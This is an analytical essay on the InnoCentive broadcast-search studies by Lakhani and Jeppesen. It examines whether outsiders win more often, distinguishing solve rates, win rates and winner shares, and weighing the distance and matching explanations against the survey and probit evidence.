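# What outsider win rates in broadcast search show: selection effects and the choice of denominator

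## How broadcast search works and what is claimed from it

In broadcast search, an organisation publishes a research problem it has not solved and pays for a solution from anyone who chooses to try. Unlike an organisation that hires a contractor or consultant, it does not pick who works on the problem, and it pays only for a result. In *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving*, Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues (2006) used the name for the contests run by InnoCentive, a website where companies post scientific problems with a cash prize attached. They reported that people whose expertise lay further from a problem's field were more likely to win. Journalists and policy writers have used that result to argue that organisations should take their hard problems to outsiders. Whether the InnoCentive figures support this advice depends on how the contests select problems and people, and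 on the denominator used to calculate the win rate.

Broadcast search is much older than the InnoCentive website. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way of finding longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the board that judged the proposals, held that only astronomy could provide one, but John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, solved the problem with a clock. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009), the main study of the InnoCentive data, opens with this story, and it appears in most retellings of the study's result. Harrison was an outsider to astronomy but not to clockmaking, the trade that produced the answer.

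### The contest

InnoCentive launched in June 2001 as a spin-off from the internet incubator of the drug company Eli Lilly. It calls the firms that post problems "seekers" and the people registered on the site "solvers". In this report, an "entrant" is a solver who submits a solution.

To start a contest, the seeker firm's scientists work with InnoCentive's staff to write a two- to three-page statement of the problem, the criteria a solution must meet, the deadline and the prize. They file it under one or more scientific disciplines, and InnoCentive announces the problem to every solver in a weekly email. Anyone with internet access can register as a solver by giving a name, an email address and a list of scientific interests. InnoCentive does not screen them.

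Solvers at first see only an abstract. To read the full problem statement, they must accept an agreement on confidentiality, the prize and the transfer of intellectual property. Opening a statement requires nothing more, and many people open several before they settle on one or on none. Those who go on work alone or in small private teams, without knowing who else is trying or how many entries have come in. InnoCentive checks that each submission meets the formal requirements and passes those that do to the firm, whose scientists may reward one entry, several or none. Winners hand over the rights to their solutions once their employers have given up any claim to them. In two cases the employer refused, and Lakhani and colleagues left both out of their analysis.

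The firm and the solvers stay anonymous to each other throughout, including during judging. Because the firm does not know an entrant's degree or job, bias for or against either cannot explain any pattern among the winners.

In 58% of the contests in the study, the firm required "reduction to practice", meaning an experimentally demonstrated solution, such as an actual compound or a tested protocol. In the other 42%, a reasoned written proposal was enough. Prizes ranged from $2,000 to $105,000, with a median of $25,000, and the median time allowed was 108 days.

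*The Case for Enabling Distributed Innovation*, a set of slides by Lakhani for the US National Academies, describes one of the earliest contests, posted on 26 June 2001 with a $25,000 prize. The firm wanted 4-(4-hydroxyphenyl)butanoic acid made in no more than two steps, with an overall yield above 80%, a purity above 95% and a cost below $100 per kilogram. It also wanted a two-gram sample as proof. Of the 221 people who expressed interest, ten, from seven countries, sent in chemicals. The winner was a retired scientist with a laboratory in his backyard. He was outside the firm, but Lakhani does not give his field, so we can't tell whether he was also outside synthetic chemistry.

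### The counts from 2001 to 2005

The data run from June 2001 to January 2005. Jeppesen and Lakhani describe a process in which people drop out at each step, and the counts they report fall from one step to the next.

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Problems posted | 166, from 26 firms in 10 countries |
| Registered solvers | up to 80,000 |
| People who opened at least one full statement | 14,659 |
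| People who submitted at least one solution | 993 |
| People who won at least once | 59 |
| Winning submissions | 75 |
| Problems solved | 49 (29.5% of those posted) |

Some rows count people, one counts submissions, and the first and last count problems. The 75 winning submissions outnumber the 49 solved problems because firms rewarded two to five entries in 29% of the contests that had a winner. They outnumber the 59 winners because a few people won more than once, although 87.5% of winners won only once.

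InnoCentive started with no solvers in June 2001 and built up to 80,000 over the period, so a typical problem reached fewer people than that, and the early ones reached far fewer. On average, 240.7 people opened a problem's full statement and 9.9 submitted something. Across the 166 problems, that comes to about 40,000 openings and 1,640 submissions. These totals are well above the numbers of individual people in the table because the same person could try several problems. One problem attracted 103 submissions and at least one attracted none.

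The 166 problems behind the outsider finding come from early in InnoCentive's history. *A Kickstarter approach to science*, a later article in Maclean's, described the platform as about fifteen years old, with 350,000 solvers and more than 2,000 contests run.

### Three questions that sound alike

People who cite InnoCentive on outsiders tend to run together three quantities:

1. The solve rate: what share of the posted problems ends with a prize?
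2. The outsider win rate: what share of the outsiders who try, or who could have tried, wins, and how does it compare with the share of insiders?
3. The outsider share of winners: of all the people who win, how many are outsiders?

The solve rate is the share of problems that were solved, so it would be 29.5% whether all of the winners were experts in the field or none were.

The outsider win rate and the outsider share of winners are easy to confuse because both relate outsiders to wins. Suppose a set of contests draws 900 entrants from inside the relevant field and 100 from outside it. If 45 insiders (5%) and 10 outsiders (10%) win, an outsider is twice as likely to win as an insider, but outsiders make up only 10 of the 55 winners, or 18%. If instead 45 of 900 outsiders and 10 of 100 insiders win, outsiders make up 82% of the winners but are half as likely to win as insiders.

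The general relation is short. If outsiders make up a share *s* of the entrants and win *r* times as often as insiders, then their share of the winners is

*sr* / (*sr* + 1 − *s*).

If *s* is one tenth, outsiders have to win more than nine times as often as insiders to make up most of the winners. So nobody can work out the outsider share of winners from the relative win rate, or the reverse, without knowing who entered.

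The three figures are also useful for different decisions. A firm deciding whether to post a problem needs the solve rate. A physicist deciding whether to spend a month on a toxicology problem needs the win rate of people like her, and she needs to know whether that rate covers everyone who considered such a problem or only those who decided to submit a solution. The outsider share of winners is useful mostly to historians of problem solving.

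Jeppesen and Lakhani estimated a version of the outsider win rate. They surveyed the people who had submitted solutions, asked how far the problem lay from their own field, and found that those who put it further away were somewhat more likely to have won. This result is based on 320 survey respondents. The "over 12,000 scientists" in their abstract are people who opened a problem statement, and nearly all of them submitted nothing.

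### How the finding travels

The confusion between outsiders' chance of winning and their share of the winners began in the abstract of the 2006 working paper. In the body of the paper, Lakhani and colleagues describe how the chance of winning varies with a solver's distance from the field. In the abstract, they write that successful solvers solved problems "at the boundary or outside of their fields of expertise", which reads as a description of where winners come from. Neither that paper nor the later one gives the share of winners who placed themselves outside the field.

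Lakhani and colleagues also use "outsider" in two senses, first for anyone outside the firm that owns the problem and later for people from distant disciplines. The 29.5% is a success rate for outsiders only in the first sense, because every InnoCentive winner is then an outsider by definition.

Both confusions reached the public within weeks. Martha Lagace interviewed Lakhani for a Harvard Business School publication in November 2006, and Open Access News' *Open source science* (2006) reprinted a long passage. Lagace wrote there that outsiders, whom she defined as people with expertise at the periphery of a problem's field, "were most likely to find answers and do so quickly". This could be a claim about an outsider's chances or about who usually wins, and she names no group that would settle which. Neither paper supports the claim about speed. Jeppesen and Lakhani report that winning solutions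 arrived after 84 days on average, but they do not compare outsiders with insiders on speed. Another reprint, P2P Foundation's *On the value of openness in scientific research*, follows the sentence about outsiders with the statement that broadcasting had solved nearly one-third of the problems. That figure is the solve rate, but its placement may lead readers to credit those solutions to people from other disciplines.

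In a July 2008 New York Times article on InnoCentive, Dean (2008) quoted Lakhani as saying that solvers were more likely to succeed the further a problem lay from their expertise. This fairly summarizes the survey result if it is read as applying only to people who had already submitted something. CBS News repeated the quotation the same week but attached it to "the 250 challenges it has solved", which changed the base from submitters to solved problems. A collection of solved problems contains only winners, so it cannot show anyone's chance of winning. It could show only the share of winners who were outsiders, which Lakhani had not reported.

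The example in both stories was a $20,000 prize for a way to keep oil from freezing in the storage tanks of an Alaskan spill-recovery programme. John Davis won it with a technique from the concrete business, where workers vibrate the mix to stop it setting too soon. The case illustrates how knowledge can cross from one trade to another, but it is very weak evidence of how often outsiders win, because a reporter looking for an example will pick a surprising winner over a predictable one.

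Policy readers got a more careful account in places. Lakhani's slides separate the question of who wins from that of which problems get solved, which he links to the variety of scientific interests among the solvers. Steve Kelman, a Harvard professor who once ran the US government's procurement policy office, wrote about the finding in a 2012 column, *Why contests are a smart procurement tool*. The body of the column correctly says that the further outside their field submitters placed the problem, the more likely they were to win. The line under the headline reverses this, saying that groundbreaking ideas are more likely to come from people on the fringe, which is a claim about the outsider share of winners. Kelman then suggests that contests might help government even more than they help private firms, because they bring in players from outside the usual group. This concerns neither outsiders'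 chances of winning nor their share of winners, and to support it he would need solve rates and a comparison between contests and ordinary contracting. Jeppesen and Lakhani had advised caution about extending their results to every kind of problem a firm may face.

Forbes (2017) omits the numbers altogether. The article advises anyone struggling with creativity to consider reaching out to outsiders, and it mentions InnoCentive as one of the places where they are active. This advice is too general for any of the three quantities to confirm or refute.

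### Two readings of the same figures

Jeppesen and Lakhani set out two possibilities before they turn to their data, and the dispute over what the figures mean is still between these two. On the distance reading, outsiders win because they are free of the field's assumptions and see the problem in a way its experts do not. On the matching reading, a broadcast works by reaching, among thousands of strangers, the few specialists who already have the knowledge the problem needs. Under this reading, their apparent distance from the field comes from how the problems and entrants were selected and how the survey measured distance.

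People who do not object to broadcast search also support the matching reading. *Innovation Contests and Open Innovation* (2012) lists, as one expected benefit to the seeking firm, that problems will go to "those who have the most relevant expertise".

Jeppesen (2007) wrote in *Getting unusual suspects to solve R&D puzzles* that even for the toughest problems there are often people with solutions "already on their shelves". Such people have already finished the work and know it well, whatever field they consider their own.

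The readings part on four points.

1. Which problems firms post. Most of these had already defeated the firm's own scientists. The manager of the Alaskan programme told Dean that if people in the industry could easily have solved his problem, they would have. If firms post mainly what the field's usual methods have failed to crack, outsiders will do well in the contests without being better at research problems in general.
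2. Who enters. Solvers choose their contests. An outsider may bother to submit only when she already sees an answer, while an insider may have a go at anything in his area.
3. How one measures distance from a field. The study relies on each entrant's own rating, from 1 for inside to 7 for outside. A person can be far from the field under which a firm files its problem and at the very centre of the one that holds the solution.
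4. What one divides the wins by. The funnel offers registered solvers, people who opened a statement, people who submitted, and submissions, and a comparison of outsiders with insiders can come out differently for each.

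## The case that distance from the field helps

Jeppesen and Lakhani base the case for distance on an account of what makes a problem hard. A solver needs a way to represent the problem, which they call a perspective, and a rule for searching among possible answers, which they call a heuristic. Scientific training supplies both. A synthetic chemist learns how to work backwards from a target molecule through known reactions, and which reactions to try first. Other synthetic chemists have learned much the same, so a problem that defeats one of them will probably defeat the next for the same reason. Someone trained in another field represents the problem and searches for answers differently, and so may solve it when the specialists can't.

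### Why specialists get stuck in the same place

Jeppesen and Lakhani borrow an example from Scott Page, a social scientist who studies diversity in problem solving. Cartesian coordinates locate a point by its horizontal distance *x* and vertical distance *y* from a centre. They make a rectangle easy to describe, with *x* running from −*a* to *a* and *y* from −*b* to *b*. Polar coordinates locate the same point by its distance *r* from the centre and an angle *θ*, and the rectangle's outline becomes the awkward *r* = min(*a*/|cos *θ*|, *b*/|sin *θ*|). A circle of radius *a* is simpler in polar coordinates, where its equation is *r* = *a*, than in Cartesian ones, where it is *x*² + *y*² = *a*². The example shows that one object can be simple in one representation and clumsy in another. But Jeppesen and Lakhani overstate the point when they write that a solver who knew only Cartesian coordinates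 would find the circle extremely difficult or even impossible to describe, since its Cartesian equation is short.

*The Core and the Periphery in Distributed and Self-Organizing Innovation Systems* (Lakhani, 2006), the doctoral thesis that contains the earliest version of the InnoCentive study, gives a better example. The economists who worked out how to price stock options had to solve a difficult partial differential equation. One of them, Fischer Black, later realised that he could transform it into the equation for the diffusion of heat, which physicists had solved long before. A physicist shown the problem in that form would have needed no new mathematics to solve it.

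*Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* describes Lu Hong and Scott Page's formal model of this idea, in which a group of agents works on a problem in relay. Each agent has a perspective and a heuristic. One searches until it can find no further improvement, then another takes over, and the group stops when no member can improve the answer. In a landscape of possible answers where height stands for quality, an agent climbs until its heuristic offers no way up, often on a minor peak. A second agent with the same heuristic would be stuck there too, but one with a different heuristic may find a path to higher ground. In this model, a varied group can beat a group made up of the best individual searchers.

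A group of the best searchers does worse than a random group because its members tend to be alike. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, the most effective heuristics for searching a given landscape usually resemble one another, so a group of top performers ends up with similar heuristics. A random group tends to be more varied than a group of experts when the landscape is rugged and there are many heuristics to choose from.

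The model does not apply directly to InnoCentive, because entrants there work alone and never see each other's attempts. The closest thing to a relay is the single handover to the crowd from the firm's own scientists, who are stuck. But one handover may be enough for the argument. Suppose a field's usual approach solves 70% of the field's problems, and an outsider's approach solves 5%, regardless of whether the usual one works. On a new problem, the specialist is 14 times as likely to succeed. On a problem that the usual approach has already failed to solve, a second specialist who uses it has no chance, and the outsider still has a 5% chance. Real specialists differ from one another, so their chance would fall, but not to zero. On this version of the distance reading, outsiders can be much worse than specialists at most of a field's problems and still do better on those its specialists have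 failed to solve.

Jeppesen and Lakhani say that any one outsider's perspective is unlikely to help with a difficult problem, because it has to be relevant as well as different. They think broadcasting works because so many people see the problem that one of them may have a perspective that is both.

Sociological studies of medicine, molecular biology and protein crystallography found that the scientists behind major innovations tended to be marginal to the field they changed. The sociologists Gieryn and Hirsh called the advantage "focused naïveté", a useful ignorance of what everyone in the field assumes. These studies make the InnoCentive result less surprising, but they start from successful innovators and so can't be used to estimate an outsider's chances. Psychologists offer a similar explanation for individuals. *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive-Search Processes, and Creativity* (Acar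 and van den Ende, 2016) summarises the common argument that knowledge of a field shapes a person's first mental picture of a problem, which can be hard to abandon when the problem is intractable.

*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) reviews earlier work in which diversity mattered more than individual ability when people estimated a quantity, while ability tended to matter more when they solved hard technical or mathematical problems. InnoCentive's problems are hard and technical, so these findings may limit the case for distance. The comparison is loose, since those studies were about how groups perform, not what happens after one group of experts has failed. Still, theory alone is not enough to determine whether distance should help in these contests.

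### The survey and the model

Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed people who had entered InnoCentive's contests. The company's chief scientific officer emailed all 993 of them a link to a 20-minute online questionnaire. Of the 377 who replied, 320 gave answers complete enough to use, and 39 of those 320 had won. Winners answered about their most recent win, and everyone else about their most recent submission. The email included the abstract of that problem and a link to the person's own entry, so nobody had to rely wholly on memory.

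In the key question, respondents rated how far the problem was from their own field on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 marked the field's boundary. The average was 2.9, so the typical entrant was working within their own field. Respondents also rated their prior familiarity with similar problems, again from 1 to 7, and estimated the hours they had spent. InnoCentive's database showed who had won, how many scientific interests each person had listed at registration, and whether these included the problem's main discipline. Because the wins came from the database, respondents could not exaggerate their success.

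Jeppesen and Lakhani then fitted a probit model, a standard way of relating a yes-or-no outcome to several characteristics at once:

P(win) = Φ(*b*₀ + *b*₁ × distance + *b*₂ × female + *b*₃ × familiarity + *b*₄ × number of interests + *b*₅ × interest match + *b*₆ × hours)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A positive coefficient means the chance of winning rises with that characteristic when the others stay the same.

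A model of this kind has a weakness when people choose their own contests, because whatever makes them enter may also make them win. Jeppesen and Lakhani therefore added a first stage estimating how likely each of 12,786 people who had opened a problem statement was to submit. They based the estimate on the prize, whether the problem required experimental proof, how well it matched the person's interests, how many problems the person had opened before, and gender and ethnicity inferred from names. People were less likely to submit when the prize was larger or experimental proof was required, and women were less likely to submit than men. The second stage, which covers only the 320 survey respondents, allows for a correlation between the unmeasured reasons for submitting and for winning. The first stage leaves out expertise distance because they knew it only for the respondents.

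Their preferred version gives these estimates for the chance of winning:

| Characteristic of the entrant | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise distance (per point on the 1–7 scale) | 0.087 | 0.045 |
| Female | 0.671 | 0.231 |
| Familiarity with similar problems (per point) | 0.086 | 0.055 |
| Interests include the problem's discipline | −0.033 | 0.175 |
| Number of interests listed | −0.015 | 0.007 |
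| Hours spent | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The coefficient on distance is positive, as predicted. Harder work by outsiders does not explain this, because the model controls for hours spent, and hours and distance are almost uncorrelated in the sample anyway.

The result is also harder to apply because the model holds familiarity fixed. It compares two people who have seen similar problems equally often, one of whom places the problem further from his own field. Outsiders are usually less familiar with such problems, and in this sample each extra point of distance goes with about 0.37 of a point less familiarity. Taken at face value, the familiarity coefficient implies that this cancels roughly a third of the gain from distance, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish that familiarity helps.

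The coefficient for being a woman, 0.671, is larger than the whole effect of moving from 1 to 7 on the distance scale, although it rests on 32 women, seven of whom had won. Jeppesen and Lakhani included gender because they distinguish technical marginality, which is distance from the problem's field, from social marginality, which is exclusion from the establishment of one's own profession. They use being a woman in science as a proxy for social marginality. They see the result as further support for the value of marginal people, but they also suggest that women may enter only when they are very confident of their solution. A woman who wins a chemistry contest may be a chemist, so the gender result is not evidence that coming from another field helps.

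### How large and how certain the effect is

Jeppesen and Lakhani report that each extra point of distance raises the odds of winning by 3.3%, and that being female raises the probability by 23.4%. Both figures appear to be percentage points, despite the word "odds". At the sample's average answers, the published equation predicts a 58% chance of winning, and from that baseline the two coefficients produce almost exactly these gains.

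That 58% is a strange starting point, since only about 12% of the respondents had won. The figures differ because the two-stage model predicts how people who opened a statement would do if all of them submitted, whereas the 12% describes people who did submit. The same coefficient has a smaller effect at 12% than at 58%. For someone with a 12% chance of winning, an ordinary probit with a coefficient of 0.087 gives about 1.7 extra percentage points per step on the scale. For a person deciding whether to enter, a figure near 1.7 is a better guide than 3.3.

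The estimate is also imprecise. The coefficient is just under twice its standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.175, so the data are consistent with both no effect and an effect twice as large as the one reported. Without a control for gender, the coefficient is almost the same (0.085), but Jeppesen and Lakhani mark it as significant only at the 10% level. The sample has only 39 winners, so a few different answers could have changed the result substantially.

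The result held in most of the checks they ran. They recomputed the standard errors using 100 random resamples of the data, limited the first stage to the 9,074 people who had opened one of the 93 problems that the survey respondents had worked on, and added a control for holding a doctorate. None of these changes materially affected the findings. They also tested whether the effect of distance rose and then fell, and found no significant curve.

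The result held up less well in one check. About a tenth of the respondents had worked in teams, and the survey had not asked how far their teammates were from the field. When Jeppesen and Lakhani dropped these 36 people, the coefficient fell from 0.087 to 0.080 and the p-value rose from 0.05 to 0.11, above the usual threshold for significance. (The text of their manuscript prints the coefficients as 0.87 and 0.80, but its table shows that the decimal point is misplaced.) They attribute the loss of significance to the smaller sample, which seems fair because the estimate barely changed. Teams were probably not driving the result, but it was close to the threshold even in the full sample.

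### The earlier analysis of the same survey

In their 2006 working paper, Lakhani and colleagues used a simpler model, an ordinary logit on 295 respondents. A logit does the same job as a probit with a slightly different curve. They did not correct for the choice to enter or control for gender. Instead, they controlled for time spent, the type of solution required and people's reasons for taking part. The coefficient on distance was 0.398 per standard deviation, with a standard error of 0.197 and a p-value of 0.044.

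They describe this as a 10% rise in the probability of winning when a problem is completely outside the solver's field rather than inside it. Judging by their graph, they appear to mean percentage points. If distance varied as much in this sample as in the later one, a rise of that size would take an entrant's chance of winning from about 4% or 5% to about 14% or 15%. That is a considerable relative advantage, but the complete outsider would still lose about six times out of seven. Several other characteristics had larger coefficients on the same standardised scale, including enjoyment of problem solving (0.668), having free time (0.559) and wanting the prize money (0.503).

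In the raw data from Lakhani's thesis, winners rated their problems at 3.35 on average and other entrants at 2.79 (p = 0.06). Both averages are below 4, the mark for the boundary of the field, so the typical winner was still working within their own field, only a little nearer its edge than the typical loser. The thesis also reports a probit on the same 295 people, with a distance coefficient of 0.209 and a standard error of 0.104.

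The thesis, the working paper and the published article agree on the direction of the effect, so the effect does not depend on one choice of model. But all three use the same survey. If chance or uneven response gave that survey an unusual set of winners, all three would share the error.

### Varied entrants and solved problems

Like the Hong and Page model, one of Lakhani and colleagues' results is about groups. They examined which problems got solved, using 132 of the 166. For each problem, they counted how many different scientific interests its entrants had collectively selected from a list of 56 at registration. They controlled for the prize, the time allowed, the type of solution, the discipline, the year, the number of registered solvers, the number of submissions and the firm's earlier experience of posting problems.

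Problems that drew entrants with more varied interests were solved more often. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of distinct interests raised the predicted chance of a solution by 39% (p = 0.002). This result is statistically much stronger than any of the study's results on individual distance. The number of submissions made no detectable difference in the full model, and the researchers suggest that the range of approaches matters more than the number of entries. But when only variety was added to the model, more submissions were still associated with a better chance of a solution. That association disappeared only when the model also included the average number of interests ticked per entrant.

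They also found that problems were solved more often when each entrant had ticked fewer interests. They interpret a short list as a sign of a specialist, which would mean that a crowd of specialists from many fields is more likely to solve a problem. This fits well with the perspectives argument, in which an outsider is useful because she brings a well-developed method from elsewhere. It gives little support to the idea that a fresh mind is enough.

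There are two reasons to be careful with the 39%. The estimate for variety more than doubled when the model included the average number of interests per entrant, a closely correlated measure, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on what else is in the model. It is also uncertain whether variety helped solve the problems. Lakhani calls it a puzzle why some problems attract varied specialists, and suggests that these problems may be easier or may be solvable from several directions. An easy problem would then attract a varied crowd and get solved without the variety having helped.

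Even if variety does help, the result does not identify who wins. Lakhani and colleagues illustrate the result with a drug company that needed a biomarker to identify a particular group of patients. The problem interested 739 solvers from more than 15 fields, and InnoCentive received 30 proposals from them. The winner, a molecular biologist from Argentina, was a stranger to the firm, but molecular biology is a natural place to look for a biomarker. The matching reading predicts this kind of winner.

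### The crystallographer and the polymer

Jeppesen and Lakhani base much of their argument on two InnoCentive cases. In the first, a firm's laboratory had observed a pathology during a drug-discovery programme but did not understand its significance for toxicology. The firm consulted leading toxicologists, both internal and external, without success. It then posted the problem, and within weeks a scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography, which uses crystals to study protein structure, had solved it with methods common in her field. She would not normally have come across toxicology problems.

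The perspectives argument predicts this outcome, in which the toxicologists all failed and a method routine in another field succeeded. But she may have had good reason to recognise the problem as one suited to her. The working paper by Lakhani and colleagues lists only three posted problems under toxicology. One of them, with a prize of $5,000, asked for the toxicological significance of "paracrystalline arrays" (regular, crystal-like structures) in mitochondria. Neither paper identifies this as the problem she solved. If it was, the problem concerned crystals, even though the firm had filed it under toxicology.

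The second case concerned a food-grade polymer that could serve as a delivery vehicle. Four people won prizes for it: an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agribusiness, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin, and an industrial scientist. Each used an approach from their own background that was new to the firm, and the solutions worked by different mechanisms. This is better evidence for the perspectives argument than the crystallographer's case, because it shows that one problem had several workable representations. The winners were not all equally distant from the problem, though, since a specialist in drug delivery is a fairly obvious person to ask about a delivery vehicle. The data also included 12 other polymer problems, which were open to the same worldwide crowd, and nobody solved any of them.

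Jeppesen and Lakhani add an example from outside their data, a chemical engineering problem that a physicist solved with principles of electromagnetism. Such cases show that knowledge from a distant field can solve a problem that specialists could not, but like the Alaskan oil tanks example, they don't show how often this happens.

Jeppesen and Lakhani expect the chance of success to follow an inverted U, rising at first with the solver's distance from the field and then falling as the solver's knowledge becomes irrelevant. Their data would show mainly the rising part, because people who judged themselves too far from a problem probably never submitted anything. They recommend a middle position, where the solver knows enough to recognise what the problem needs but isn't tied to the field's usual approach.

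### Later evidence from contests

The main later contest study that points in the same direction is Acar and van den Ende's *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive-Search Processes, and Creativity*, which analysed 230 solutions from a science contest platform. According to Pacific Standard's *How to Win a Science Contest*, the platform was InnoCentive, and participants reported how much expertise they had in the area of the last problem they had worked on, how many scientific fields they had searched for ideas, and how much effort they had made. The researchers measured creativity as each participant's odds of winning, calculated from the contests that person had won.

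In one study, people further from the field produced more creative solutions when they focused their search on a few areas, whereas people close to the field did better when they combined knowledge from a wide variety of sources and put in a lot of effort.

This fits the perspectives argument well, because an outsider already has an unfamiliar method and gains by concentrating on it, as the crystallographer did, while an insider has to find one. It also weakens any general claim for outsiders, because an insider who searches widely and works hard can make up the disadvantage. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Creative Power of ‘Outsiders’* quotes the researchers as saying that organisations should encourage outsiders and that insiders can overcome their problems with creativity by spending time on other fields.

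The study is only a partly independent replication of the earlier survey. Both rely on people's own reports of their expertise, and both use InnoCentive, so anything peculiar to the problems that firms post there could affect both. The study is also smaller, with 230 solutions against the survey's 320 usable answers. If Pacific Standard describes the measure correctly, the questions were about one recent problem, while the odds of winning came from a person's whole record, which makes the link between distance and success less direct.

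Some later work cites the original finding as settled without testing it again. *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (2019), a paper on recruiting solvers through social networks, reports that the best ideas on InnoCentive came from women and from people in a different technical field. The original evidence, a coefficient on a self-rating scale, can't justify a claim that strong, particularly since the average winner placed the problem inside their own field.

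Lakhani and colleagues later ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, a platform for programmers, about a difficult problem in aligning genetic sequences. *Crowdsourcing for Bioinformatics* (2013) reports that 733 people took part, that 122 of them submitted solutions, and that they spent an estimated 2,684 hours on it in total. These figures show how much effort a contest can attract, but testing whether distance helps would require the success rates of people with and without a background in biology.

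*Adapting to LLMs* (2025) reviews research in which several groups of people each produced more novel solutions for domains other than their own. Since each group was an insider in one domain and an outsider in others, the pattern is hard to explain by one group being more inventive. But the research measured novelty, whereas firms on InnoCentive pay only for solutions that meet their criteria.

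## The case that winners are specialists who found a matching problem

A winning entry has to work, so whoever wrote it must know something relevant to the problem. On the matching reading, this knowledge is enough to explain the win. If the winner's field differs from the one under which the firm filed the problem, the difference makes her harder for the firm to find but gives her no advantage.

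Jeppesen and Lakhani describe a narrower version of this explanation as the main alternative to their own. In that version, people solve problems mostly with what they already know, so a chemist is most likely to win a chemistry contest. Broadcasting would then help the firm reach experts at the core of the field whom it had never heard of. The stronger version requires only that the expert's knowledge match the solution, whatever field she comes from.

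### Distant search for the firm, local search for the solver

In 2012, the management scholars Allan Afuah and Christopher Tucci developed this idea into a theory. Firms find it easiest to look for answers close to what they already know, which management researchers call local search. When the answer lies far from the firm's own knowledge, the firm needs distant search, which is harder because its staff may not know where to look or how to recognise a good answer. If the firm posts the problem, a solver whose knowledge is close to the answer can find it through local search.

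The crystallographer who solved the toxicology problem fits this account well. She needed only the common methods of her field, while the firm's toxicologists would have had to guess that crystallography was relevant and then learn it. This explanation holds even if she shared toxicology's assumptions.

Afuah and Tucci compared posting a problem to a crowd with solving it internally and with giving it to a single contractor. A firm that hires a contractor has to decide in advance which kind of specialist it needs, and it may not know if the problem is far from its own expertise. *Reflections on the 2022 AMR Decade Award* (Afuah and Tucci, 2023) describes crowdsourcing as a market with no contracts agreed beforehand, so the firm does not have to choose a kind of specialist in advance.

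They did not claim that posting always works better. Viscusi and Tucci, in *Distinguishing “Crowded” Organizations from Groups and Communities*, list the conditions from the 2012 paper that favour it:

- The problem is easy to define and pass on, and it separates into parts.
- The knowledge it requires lies outside the firm's expertise, and is complex and hard to put into writing.
- The necessary know-how is widespread in the crowd.
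- People have to use the solution before they can evaluate it, and the evaluation needs many users.
- Information technology is cheap and widespread, which strengthens the effect of the other conditions.

The first two conditions are compatible. A firm can easily send a short problem statement around the world but can't easily acquire the years of practice behind an answer, so it is easier to take the problem to people who already have the knowledge. InnoCentive's contests seem to meet both conditions but not the one about evaluation, because the firm's own scientists judge the entries against criteria set in advance. The evaluation condition suits consumer products better.

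Under Afuah and Tucci's condition about know-how, a solution is more likely when many people in the crowd know how to produce it. Jeppesen and Lakhani emphasize instead that broadcasting works because one person among thousands may have an unusual but relevant perspective. Both can be true of the same case, as with the crystallographer, whose methods were unusual among toxicologists but ordinary among crystallographers.

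The theory is about the distance between the firm's knowledge and the answer, so it does not predict whether winners will be outsiders. The InnoCentive survey was about a different distance, the one between the entrant's field and the problem. A food company with no polymer chemists might post a problem that many polymer chemists could solve. The search would be distant for the company, but the winner would be an insider.

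### Who is in the crowd

Most people who entered InnoCentive's contests were highly trained. Among the survey's respondents, 65% held doctorates and 19.1% held other advanced degrees. On average, respondents had finished their formal education 16 years earlier.

These figures do little to show which of the two readings is right, because a doctorate shows that someone is a specialist but not that she specialises in the problem's field. The crystallographer, for example, had a doctorate but was still an outsider to toxicology.

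In *The Myth of Amateur Crowds*, Brabham argues more broadly that crowdsourcing relies on professionals. The journalist Jeff Howe, who coined the word "crowdsourcing" in 2006, subtitled his blog about it "Tracking the Rise of the Amateur". Brabham calls this picture of the amateur, as a bored office worker with creative energy to spare, romantic. In 2007, he surveyed 651 contributors to iStockphoto, a website that sells stock photographs. Asked which word best described them, 47% chose "professional", 23% "hobbyist" and 14% "amateur". Of the contributors surveyed, 44% had more than five years of paid artistic experience. He also describes a bus stop shelter design contest that was meant to attract amateurs but drew most of its designs from architects, urban planners and graphic designers, or from students of those subjects.

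In 2012, Brabham developed the essay into a journal article with the same title, analysing more than 100 press articles containing both "crowdsourcing" and "amateur". He found that journalists portrayed crowds as hobbyists, while the research on actual crowds pointed to professionals and experts who had chosen to take part. His main concern was labour rights, since people who think of a crowd as hobbyists are less likely to ask whether it gets fair pay.

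The press articles show how journalists write about crowds, and a search for the word "amateur" will favour articles that use the stereotype. Brabham relies on surveys, including his own, for evidence of who is in the crowds, but he has no separate survey of InnoCentive. The essay's statement that nearly 70% of InnoCentive's solvers held doctorates comes from Lakhani and colleagues, who reported 65.8% of their respondents. *Crowdsourcing for Capitalism*, a blog review of the 2012 article, gives the article's InnoCentive figures as 65% with doctorates and 19% with other advanced degrees, which match those in Jeppesen and Lakhani's study. Brabham's work therefore adds nothing new on InnoCentive, but it shows that trained people make up much of the crowd elsewhere.

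The iStockphoto result supports the narrower version of the matching reading more directly than the doctorates do, because professional photographers selling photographs are working in their own field. But iStockphoto's contributors sell finished pictures rather than attempt a problem that others have already failed to solve, and Brabham does not report whether the professionals sold more than the amateurs.

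### What the winners already had

The most direct evidence for matching is that winners often started from work that already existed. In the earlier analysis of the survey, Lakhani and colleagues asked 40 winners whether they had drawn on solutions that they or other people had developed before. Their percentages convert into these numbers:

| Earlier solutions the winner drew on | Winners |
|---|---|
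| Both their own and other people's | 17 |
| Only their own | 5 |
| Only other people's | 7 |
| None | 11 |

Of the 40 winners, 29 (72.5%) built partly or wholly on earlier solutions. Twenty-two made major changes to an earlier solution, either their own or someone else's. Only nine used a solution of their own with minor changes or none, so Jeppesen's phrase about solutions "already on their shelves" describes a minority of these winners.

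Non-winners also drew on earlier solutions, and Jeppesen and Lakhani found no significant difference in how the two groups used them (p = 0.147). The survey also asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they had entered because they already knew how to get the solution. Winners averaged 3.70 and non-winners 3.75, both just below the point marked "somewhat true". These comparisons give no reason to think that reusing earlier work separates winners from non-winners, though with so few winners they could have missed a moderate difference.

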